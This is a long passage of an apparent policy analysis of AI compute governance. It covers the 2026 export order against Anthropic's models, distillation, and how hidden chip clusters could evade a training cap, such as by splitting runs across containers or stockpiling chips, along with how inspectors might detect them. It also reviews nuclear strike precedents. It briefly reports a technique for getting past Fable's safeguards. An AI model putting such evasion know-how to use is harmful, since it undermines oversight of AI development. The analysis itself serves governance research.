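The remote access rule appeared days later. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called it a sign that the Huang affair was influencing policy. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Renting chips through third countries had been an obvious gap in the controls for years, but the government issued a rule against it only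 after the scandal.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, an American developer. The company had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had few safeguards, went to selected organisations to find and repair security flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

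#### The stated reason

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's explanation, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make the model work as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

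Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code demonstrating an attack, but all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

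Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is correct, the order removed an ability from Anthropic's customers that anyone could still get elsewhere, including from a developer in China outside the Commerce Department's control. The department may have worried more about what the technique might unlock next, since Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Lutnick could have made that argument in the letter, but he did not.

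#### The legal power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The department had used them before to block chip sales to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to put interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and the second covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second is a poor match for the order, because Lutnick restricted the models for all foreigners, including those from allied countries.

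A harder question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user in Canada can send a question to an American data centre and get an answer without the model's weights leaving the country. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is generally not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

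Rozenshtein finds the government's case plausible if it concerns the model's output. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify blocking such answers, but a ban on all foreign use would need proof that Anthropic's filters didn't work. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers another argument, that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. It finds this argument weak because people can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States don't cover finished programs.

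One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later.

The November rule on rented chips avoids part of this difficulty because it requires a licence to ship the hardware to the data centre. That shipment is plainly an export, so the department doesn't have to prove that renting out computing power is one.

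#### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic. A letter on 30 June lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

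Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about ways around their safeguards, and substantial computing power for government testing and research. Some of these commitments continued existing work.

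According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. One department had shut down a leading AI product worldwide and restored it 18 days later, without publishing any evidence.

#### A licensing system without a licensing law

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad release in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to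 Anthropic and could hardly regard the request as optional.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but warns that under a secret system officials could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election.

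Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, far faster than any inspection under the MIRI draft, which is encouraging for someone designing a compute cap. But it obeyed because it is an American company running its models on its own servers. Lutnick could not have used a letter to recall a model that people had already downloaded or to make a Chinese developer stop. The order also restricted the use of two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train a larger one.

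### What the controls have done to China

China has much less computing power than it would probably have bought without the controls. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could attribute only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, less than 6 per cent, to Chinese owners. The real figure may be higher, since many chips have no known owner. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

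If those 1.12 million chips average the power of an H100, a tenth of them could still complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in under nine months, which would violate even the loosest proposed cap. Export controls make Chinese companies run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers and release models later, but they don't keep a determined government below a fixed cap.

The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Much of the demand Nvidia used to meet can now go to Huawei and other domestic firms, though making powerful chips in large numbers is harder without ASML's best machines. China would probably have supported its own chip industry anyway, but the American restrictions gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips.

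#### Distillation

A developer can get around a shortage of chips by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer opens accounts with the stronger model's owner and collects answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models.

Distillation gives China some of the benefit of American computing power without the export of any chips. The Chinese company pays for its questions to the American model and a smaller training run of its own, because the American company has already paid for the large one. Distillation would also weaken a compute cap. Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and a second developer used 10^24 FLOP to train another model on its answers. An inspector who counted only the second developer's FLOP would find no breach of a 10^24 ceiling, although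 much of the second model's ability came from the first training run, which was a hundred times larger.

Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, because the student model learns from what the teacher model can already do. If every country stopped training larger models, developers could still distil the existing ones into smaller models, but they would have no stronger teacher to copy. The teacher model's owner can look for suspicious accounts and close them, though a buyer can spread its questions over many ordinary-looking accounts.

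It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Better algorithms, rented chips or smuggled chips could also explain why Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

How Chinese companies are catching up matters for judging the controls. If they are mostly copying, the chip shortage may still be holding back their independent work, and American officials can blame lax security at American companies. If the cause is better algorithms, restricting chips delays them less each year. Both probably contribute, but nobody outside the companies has the records needed to tell how much.

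### Who gained

The United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and Google alone had roughly a quarter of the world total, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Export controls explain only part of this lead. The European Union has less than 5 per cent, although the United States has not cut it off as it has China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on how quickly a country can build. They estimate that a large data centre takes 24 months to build in the United States and 42 in Germany.

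The American armed forces gain if their rivals have weaker AI, which is one of the stated purposes of the controls. But their relations with American developers are not always good. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This is consistent with selective enforcement, though it does not prove that officials were punishing Anthropic.

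No company has stayed in favour permanently. Nvidia won permission to sell the H20 and H200 but then faced the November rule. American cloud companies did better, since the same rule makes it harder for many of their foreign competitors to buy chips. Smugglers who aren't caught profit from the gap between a chip's price in the United States and what a Chinese buyer will pay, and stricter controls tend to widen that gap.

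Foreign customers of American AI lost access in June, though they had done nothing wrong. A technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could turn it off. Some may switch to Chinese models they can download and run themselves.

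## How large a hidden AI project could be

Officials must know about a chip to refuse it an export licence or let its permission to run expire. A hidden project is AI development on chips that inspectors and rival states do not know about, so it would escape both measures. How badly it could undermine a compute cap depends largely on how many chips a government or company can hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could monitor declared chips and track new ones even under a low cap, partly because a secret factory for frontier chips would for now be too large and complicated to build. As the cap falls, they expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because smaller clusters look more like ordinary buildings. If tracking works, no new chips can reach hidden sites after the agreement begins, so inspectors need to search only once, at the start.

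### What a satellite can see

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the best clue from above is the machinery that gets rid of it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have such equipment. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones. Below 10 MW this clue gradually disappears:

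| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

A hundred H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container.

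The main evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, but the largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the program wasn't tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one such study can show that detection works at 10 MW, but not that it is impossible at 5 MW. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than anyone has published.

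But a real search would be harder than sorting a set of pictures. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI admits that its map of data centres will miss some obscure ones, and that sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. A 100 MW site could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records can narrow the search because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could perhaps visit every data centre above 10 MW, but not all the smaller ones. The United States alone also has millions of other businesses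 that use about as much power as 100 chips.

Other methods help mainly once someone suspects a site. A training run's heavy network traffic stays on cables inside the building, so an eavesdropper outside can't see it. Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans, even from an underground hall, but someone has to place them nearby, and the owner can dampen the vibration.

### Sites that someone is trying to hide

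These limits apply to owners who don't try to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end to be difficult. They say researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment, so this range is a judgement.

Governments can conceal more than companies can. A state can close its airspace to survey planes, stop power companies from sharing their records, and run its own generators so that no such records exist. Only satellites can survey its territory without permission. A large, secretive country would therefore be harder to search than a small one that depends on foreign goodwill, regardless of which had signed the agreement more sincerely.

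People have also suggested hiding data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines this possibility because nobody had seriously investigated how easily heat, sound or images would reveal one. It was also unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

### The chips that nobody can account for

Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, probably measured in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI normally uses to compare different chip models. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies. The remaining chips, about 4.5 million, included 1.12 million attributed to Chinese owners and 3.36 million owned by a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

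Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million H100s unaccounted for. They treat this number as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s would draw about 1,000 MW, far too much to hide in one place, but they could be split across 100 sites of 10,000 each.

The true limit could be higher, because a known owner can also hide chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and it records who owns the chips but not who uses them. Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips. If the owners of the 15.7 million secretly diverted 1 per cent, another 157,000 would be missing. Smuggling alone could account for much of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had illegally received between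 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

### How quickly hidden chips could break a cap

With 8-bit arithmetic and half of its capacity in use, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, two and a half times as many as with 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent use. At the faster rate, a cluster that ran without interruption would reach the proposed caps in these times:

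| Hidden cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 116 days | 3 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

The 10^24 FLOP cap in the MIRI draft is the hardest of these to police. A container of 100 chips could exceed it in four months, and satellite detection is already unreliable for sites a hundred times larger. Sixteen H100s, the most that an owner may keep undeclared, would need two years to reach the cap. The 16-chip threshold is sensible if inspectors can enforce it, but no known method of remote detection can find a cluster nearly that small.

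A cap of 10^27 FLOP, as in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, is much easier to enforce. Exceeding it within a year would take about 32,000 H100s, which satellites would probably find unless the owner worked hard to hide them. *A Narrow Path* also limits computing speed, to the equivalent of about 10,000 busy H100s, which is close to the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. But it requires a licence for clusters starting at 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 chips, and *Keep the Future Human* requires one starting at ten times that. Inspectors would have to find unlicensed clusters that small some other way.

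A cap that high could still miss a dangerous system that took 10^26 FLOP, which 10,000 hidden chips could train in 116 days. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would make that project illegal from its second day, but it would also outlaw many small hidden runs. These do little harm by themselves, since a container of chips that takes four months to exceed the cap would need more than 30 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

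A hidden project at the upper end of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, 100,000 H100-equivalents, would have had about as much computing capacity as all of OpenAI in 2023, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts at about 103,000. OpenAI's capacity had grown to 1.7 million by 2025, so the hidden project would have been far behind the leaders by then, but it could still easily have exceeded any of the proposed caps.

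### Better algorithms and smaller clusters

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher who helped write its draft agreement, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. One way is through better algorithms, and he cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

The difference between those rates is enormous. Suppose that a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that a hidden project is willing to spend 116 days training it. It would need the following number of H100s:

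| Start of the run | Progress of 3 times a year | Progress of 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| In 1 year | 3,300 | 170 |
| In 2 years | 1,100 | 3 |
| In 4 years | 120 | Less than one |

The cluster would shrink below MIRI's 16-chip threshold in about six years at the slower rate, or in 19 months at the faster rate. Lowering the cap every year would restrain only developers that governments could detect.

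Progress would probably be slower under a strict agreement than in these estimates, which come from a period when well-funded laboratories could run large experiments and publish the results. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. A hidden project could ignore the restrictions, but it would have far fewer researchers and chips for making its own discoveries, so it would benefit most if everyone else kept publishing.

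New methods could also make a small cluster more useful after training. Developers can already improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on a problem, and if that produced dangerous abilities, a limit on training would not cover them. Barnett expects that doing this at scale would require large clusters, which inspectors might already be watching.

Inspectors also have to find the project before it finishes. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, and the weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett says that verifying a model's deletion is an unsolved problem.

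### One training run in many buildings

A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. Ten thousand H100s would fill 100 containers of 100 chips. Each container would have an ordinary air conditioner and the electricity bill of a mid-sized business. If progress cut the number of chips needed to a third each year, the same project would need 11 containers after two years.

Splitting chips across many addresses would make them much harder to find, though they would still be illegal under the MIRI draft. The owner of 10,000 chips would need 625 addresses to stay within the 16-chip threshold at each one.

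Barnett considers several responses. Governments could limit the memory of clusters that are too small to monitor, which would make large models awkward to train on them. They could also lower the size limit further, but would then have to inspect more people's computers. Internet companies could look for the regular exchanges of data that a divided training run needs, although a skilled operator might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also search for hidden projects directly.

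Splitting a project across several sites has its own drawbacks. The sites have to keep exchanging updates over connections much slower than those inside a data centre. Each site also needs a lease, a power supply and someone to repair it, which creates more paperwork to discover and more people who might reveal the project.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, which are too common to track from the factory in the same way. If distributed training over ordinary internet connections became good enough to use these cards, counting specialised AI chips would no longer give an upper limit on the size of a hidden project.

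### Hiding chips before the ban

The best time to hide chips is before anyone has to declare them. Barnett warns that governments expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored AI capacity. Negotiations would increase the incentive to stockpile, because a secret reserve would become more valuable as an agreement looked more likely. Smuggled chips would be especially useful for such a reserve, since they often lack the sales records that investigators would follow.

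If American and Chinese owners each hid 1 per cent of their AI chips, the Americans would have far more hidden computing power. Chinese owners would have hidden about 11,000 of the 1.12 million chips attributed to them, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in three and a half months. American owners, who hold about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, would have hidden about 150,000 chips, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in eleven weeks.

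Military data centres raise a similar problem even if they are not hidden. Barnett expects that states may refuse to include chips at sensitive military sites in any count. A rival could see such a building from space, and might even know how many chips it contained, but could not check what they were used for. An honest government would face the same suspicion as a dishonest one, because it could not prove that its bases contained no forbidden project without letting foreigners inspect them.

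Barnett suggests that checking satellite images, power supplies and sales records could partly replace inspections at these sites. These checks might show that a base had not received 50,000 new chips, but they would be much less useful for finding a few hundred, which may be all a project needs after several years of better algorithms. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite distrusting each other, so leaders who were frightened enough might accept more intrusive inspections than they would today.

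A stockpile of chips also wears out. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thought that most AI chips would break after about five years of use and that a hidden project would struggle to replace them. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, a project that lost nine-tenths of its chips in five years could still get about 24 times as much from the rest as it first got from the full stockpile, provided it could learn or invent the new algorithms.

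### Plan A and the chips it cannot find

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes an agreement that could survive some successful cheating. It is a fictional history in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its writers present it as a recommendation, not a forecast, and put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

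Under Plan A, both governments control the supply of new chips, trace the old ones through sales records, and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, reports that the planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They assume China has hidden the other 1.5 per cent and is using it for the most dangerous project it can manage.

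The planners' detailed estimate is for a skilful Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. They think it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a comment quoting them under AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. Their middle estimate at that time was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of more than 100 million by then. A project member added that this figure did not yet account for the chance of detection.

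A cluster of 1.5 million H100s could exceed 10^27 FLOP in eight days, so Plan A relies on hidden projects being slow rather than on keeping them below a fixed cap. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs, would take about six times as long with a tenth of the compute. Its 80 per cent range is 3.5 to 8 times.

If the same relationship holds further down the scale, a process that takes one year with all of the world's compute would take about 26 years with 1.5 per cent of it, or 10 to 44 years across the planners' range. This roughly fits Astral Codex Ten's estimate that a hidden Chinese project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

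However, no company today has all the world's compute. The hidden project would have a tenth as much compute as a company with 15 per cent of the world's total, and would take only six times as long. If the company could have automated its research and reached superintelligence in one year, the hidden project would need six years and would finish well before 2040. The decade of safety therefore depends on what the planners compare the hidden project with, as well as on how many chips the project has.

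Plan A also tries to keep the declared projects ahead of any hidden one. The two governments let computing power grow while they hold back improvements in algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. They gradually allow more capable AI at the monitored sites, so a hidden project would have to overtake declared projects that are still improving.

This reduces the advantage of hiding chips but creates another danger. The critic Tom Davidson calls the extra computing power "dry tinder" because developers could quickly turn it to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. The planners propose putting new data centres where the other side can destroy them. But if both sides destroyed each other's data centres, hidden chips would make up a larger share of those left. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of the plan based on limiting compute would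 be easier to enforce.

### Objections to Plan A's estimates

The planners disagreed about hidden projects and still describe their uncertainty as substantial. Theft of model weights is one weak point. The scenario assumes that the two governments can eventually agree on whether they can prevent it. If they wrongly concluded that they could, a hidden project could skip the expensive training and start with a rival's finished model. It could also distil a stronger model, and the planners are looking for better ways to limit the gains from doing so.

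A commenter under the same post objected that 1.5 million H100-equivalents may already be too many. The commenter estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which would let that many chips run more than a million simulated brains at once. Doing so would require an algorithm as efficient as the brain, which no one has found. A project member replied that this concern was a reason to slow algorithmic progress and let compute grow, since a hidden project would get new algorithms anyway. The commenter then asked what would stop such a project from rediscovering methods that the rest of the world had agreed to avoid. Having fewer chips would slow the project, but the planners can't be sure by how much.

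Plan A requires laboratories to publish their research, which seems to help anyone working in secret. The planners think this would discourage companies from paying to develop new algorithms, because competitors could copy them immediately. Critics replied that companies would still profit from being first, and that people could use newly published methods to improve models they had already downloaded.

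One commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* wanted to make it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that if those laboratories discovered a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know about it and could use it in secret. The ban would keep the algorithm from most of the world and leave it with the states best able to hide a project.

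Another proposal in the same discussion was to destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. The commenter who suggested it thought rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years and spies would have a better than 70 per cent chance of discovering a hidden project. One of the planners replied that 100,000 hidden chips would matter little under Plan A but might matter a great deal if everyone else had stopped. By 2040, after ten or more years of slow improvement, such a project might be close to automating AI research while its rivals had nothing comparable. A low compute cap would have the same effect as everyone else stopping.

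### People who might give a project away

The people who install chips at a hidden site could report its owner. Scher and colleagues list AI researchers, data centre operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware sellers among those who would have to know something about a large site. They think whistleblowers are likely, because governments would probably sign an agreement to limit training compute only when many people were already worried about AI.

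They also suggest interviews and sting operations. Inspectors could question a sample of staff to check a government's statements, and police could pose as sellers of undeclared chips to see who tried to buy. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include protections for whistleblowers, four include interviews or human intelligence, and only two include tracking where AI researchers work.

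Barnett thinks tracking researchers could be useful because so few people can advance the frontier that others might notice if a government recruited a group of them and they stopped publishing. But researchers could avoid the checks by moving to a country that refused to take part. A state that kept inspectors out of its military data centres would probably also keep them away from its classified researchers. The method would also lose much of its value if AI could do the research, because a government would then need to hide fewer experts.

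Smaller projects also have fewer people who could expose them. Suppose that each person who knows about a project has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of exposure that year is 92 per cent, but with 50 it is only 22 per cent. Better algorithms would therefore make a hidden project harder to detect in two ways, by reducing both its visible equipment and its staff. Staff in a closed military programme would probably be less likely to talk than this assumes, and the Soviet Union hid a very large biological weapons programme for years.

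The AI Futures Project hopes reliable lie detectors could eventually make interviews much more powerful. It wants developers to build the detectors openly so that no single government can control the technology. Even a perfect lie detector would reveal a project only if inspectors could question someone who knew about it, and a government could offer them officials it had not told about the project.

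Governments must then be willing to act on what they learn. Plan A describes a secret Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam, and *What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts its argument that the programme would probably fail. But a related forum post by the same author objects that leaders could see good evidence of cheating and still explain it away. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly complains that the plan details how to make computing visible but has no real procedure for making decisions. A government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could always ask for more proof, and the delay might give a hidden project the few months it still needed.

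## Attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran

Israel and the United States have both attacked suspected nuclear weapons programmes in Iraq and Iran without waiting for proof. People who would use force to limit AI treat these attacks as precedents. MIRI, for example, cites some of them in support of Article XII. Each attack did physical damage, but it is less clear how much it delayed a bomb, and Iraq and Iran both became more secretive afterwards.

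### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France and was about to start up. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Iraq said the reactor was for science, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had found no violation. Israel called the raid self-defence, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, and argued that it had to act before the reactor was running because bombing it later might cause a meltdown.

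The raid destroyed the reactor, but Osirak may not have been a good route to a bomb. It was poorly suited to making plutonium, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). The new programme was very inefficient, yet within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid, though former colleagues have accused him of exaggerating.

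Other scholars doubt that Israel created Iraq's desire for a bomb. Hal Brands and David Palkki's *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) uses captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam Hussein was already saying in the late 1970s that nuclear weapons would help Arab armies fight Israel. If Saddam would have started a weapons programme anyway, the raid's main effect was to remove one route to a bomb. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force's former commander for making the American job easier.

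Both accounts are compatible with a delay of several years followed by a larger and better hidden programme. Iraq's defeat in 1991, after it invaded Kuwait, stopped the programme. If Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait, Iraq might well have had a bomb within a few years, and people would probably remember the Osirak attack as a failure.

### The law of striking first

Lawyers distinguish pre-emptive self-defence, against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive self-defence, against a danger that may develop later. The usual test for pre-emptive self-defence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers accept pre-emptive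 self-defence under some version of this test, but few accept preventive self-defence.

Israel could not meet that test in 1981, since Iraq had no bomb and the reactor had not started. *Security Council resolution 487* (1981), which all 15 members supported, including the United States, strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. It also said that Iraq was entitled to compensation and called on Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to open its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel did not open its main reactor.

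The Bush administration tried to widen the right of self-defence in 2002, arguing that governments could no longer wait for visible preparations when terrorists or rogue states might use weapons of mass destruction. A panel that reported to the UN secretary-general in 2004 disagreed. It accepted force against an imminent attack but said states should take more distant threats to the Security Council. A data centre that might one day train a dangerous AI is at least as far from an armed attack as an unfinished reactor, so bombing it would be no easier to justify.

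IAEA member states have given nuclear sites some protection by resolving that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, repeated this on the first day of the June 2025 strikes. The attacks continued for another 11 days. This time the United States took part, and it could veto any condemnation in the Security Council.

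### Inspectors in Iraq after 1991

Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 air campaign. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the American target list had two nuclear sites when the bombing began, but UN inspectors eventually found more than 20. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion article critical of such attacks, says the programme's size and progress surprised the inspectors.

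As a condition of the ceasefire, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Inspectors could go almost anywhere at short notice, and sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq complied. Iraq still tried to cheat. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as trucks carried enrichment equipment away from inspectors. That September, officials trapped a team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it from leaving with documents.

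The inspectors did far more to disarm Iraq than the bombers did. They removed Iraq's weapons-usable uranium, blew up buildings where Iraq had worked on bomb design, and supervised the destruction of 690 tonnes of chemical weapons agent. But the work took years, and Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995. UNSCOM left in December 1998, just before American and British planes bombed Iraq for obstructing inspections, and never returned.

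The arms inspections in Iraq were probably the most intrusive any country has faced, and Iraq accepted them because it had lost a war. An inspectorate for AI chips would have no comparable leverage over the United States or China.

### The invasion of 2003

By 2002 the American and British governments were saying that Iraq had revived its banned programmes. American officials claimed that aluminium tubes it had tried to buy were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Other evidence included documents about a uranium purchase from Niger and an informant's account of mobile germ-weapons laboratories. The IAEA, whose inspectors had returned in November 2002, told the Security Council in March 2003 that the Niger documents were fakes and that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month.

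The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The informant had lied, and the tubes were for artillery rockets. The invasion therefore enforced a ban that Iraq was already largely obeying. More than 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed.

Better inspections would not have prevented the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because the inspectors were right and the invading governments didn't believe them. Saddam had made the inspectors harder to believe by cheating for years and by staying vague about Iraq's weapons to frighten Iran. A country accused of hiding AI chips could face the same problem, since nobody can prove that it has no small cluster. A purchase of 10,000 AI chips would also be harder to interpret than Iraq's aluminum tubes, because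 a company has many lawful uses for the chips.

### Stuxnet

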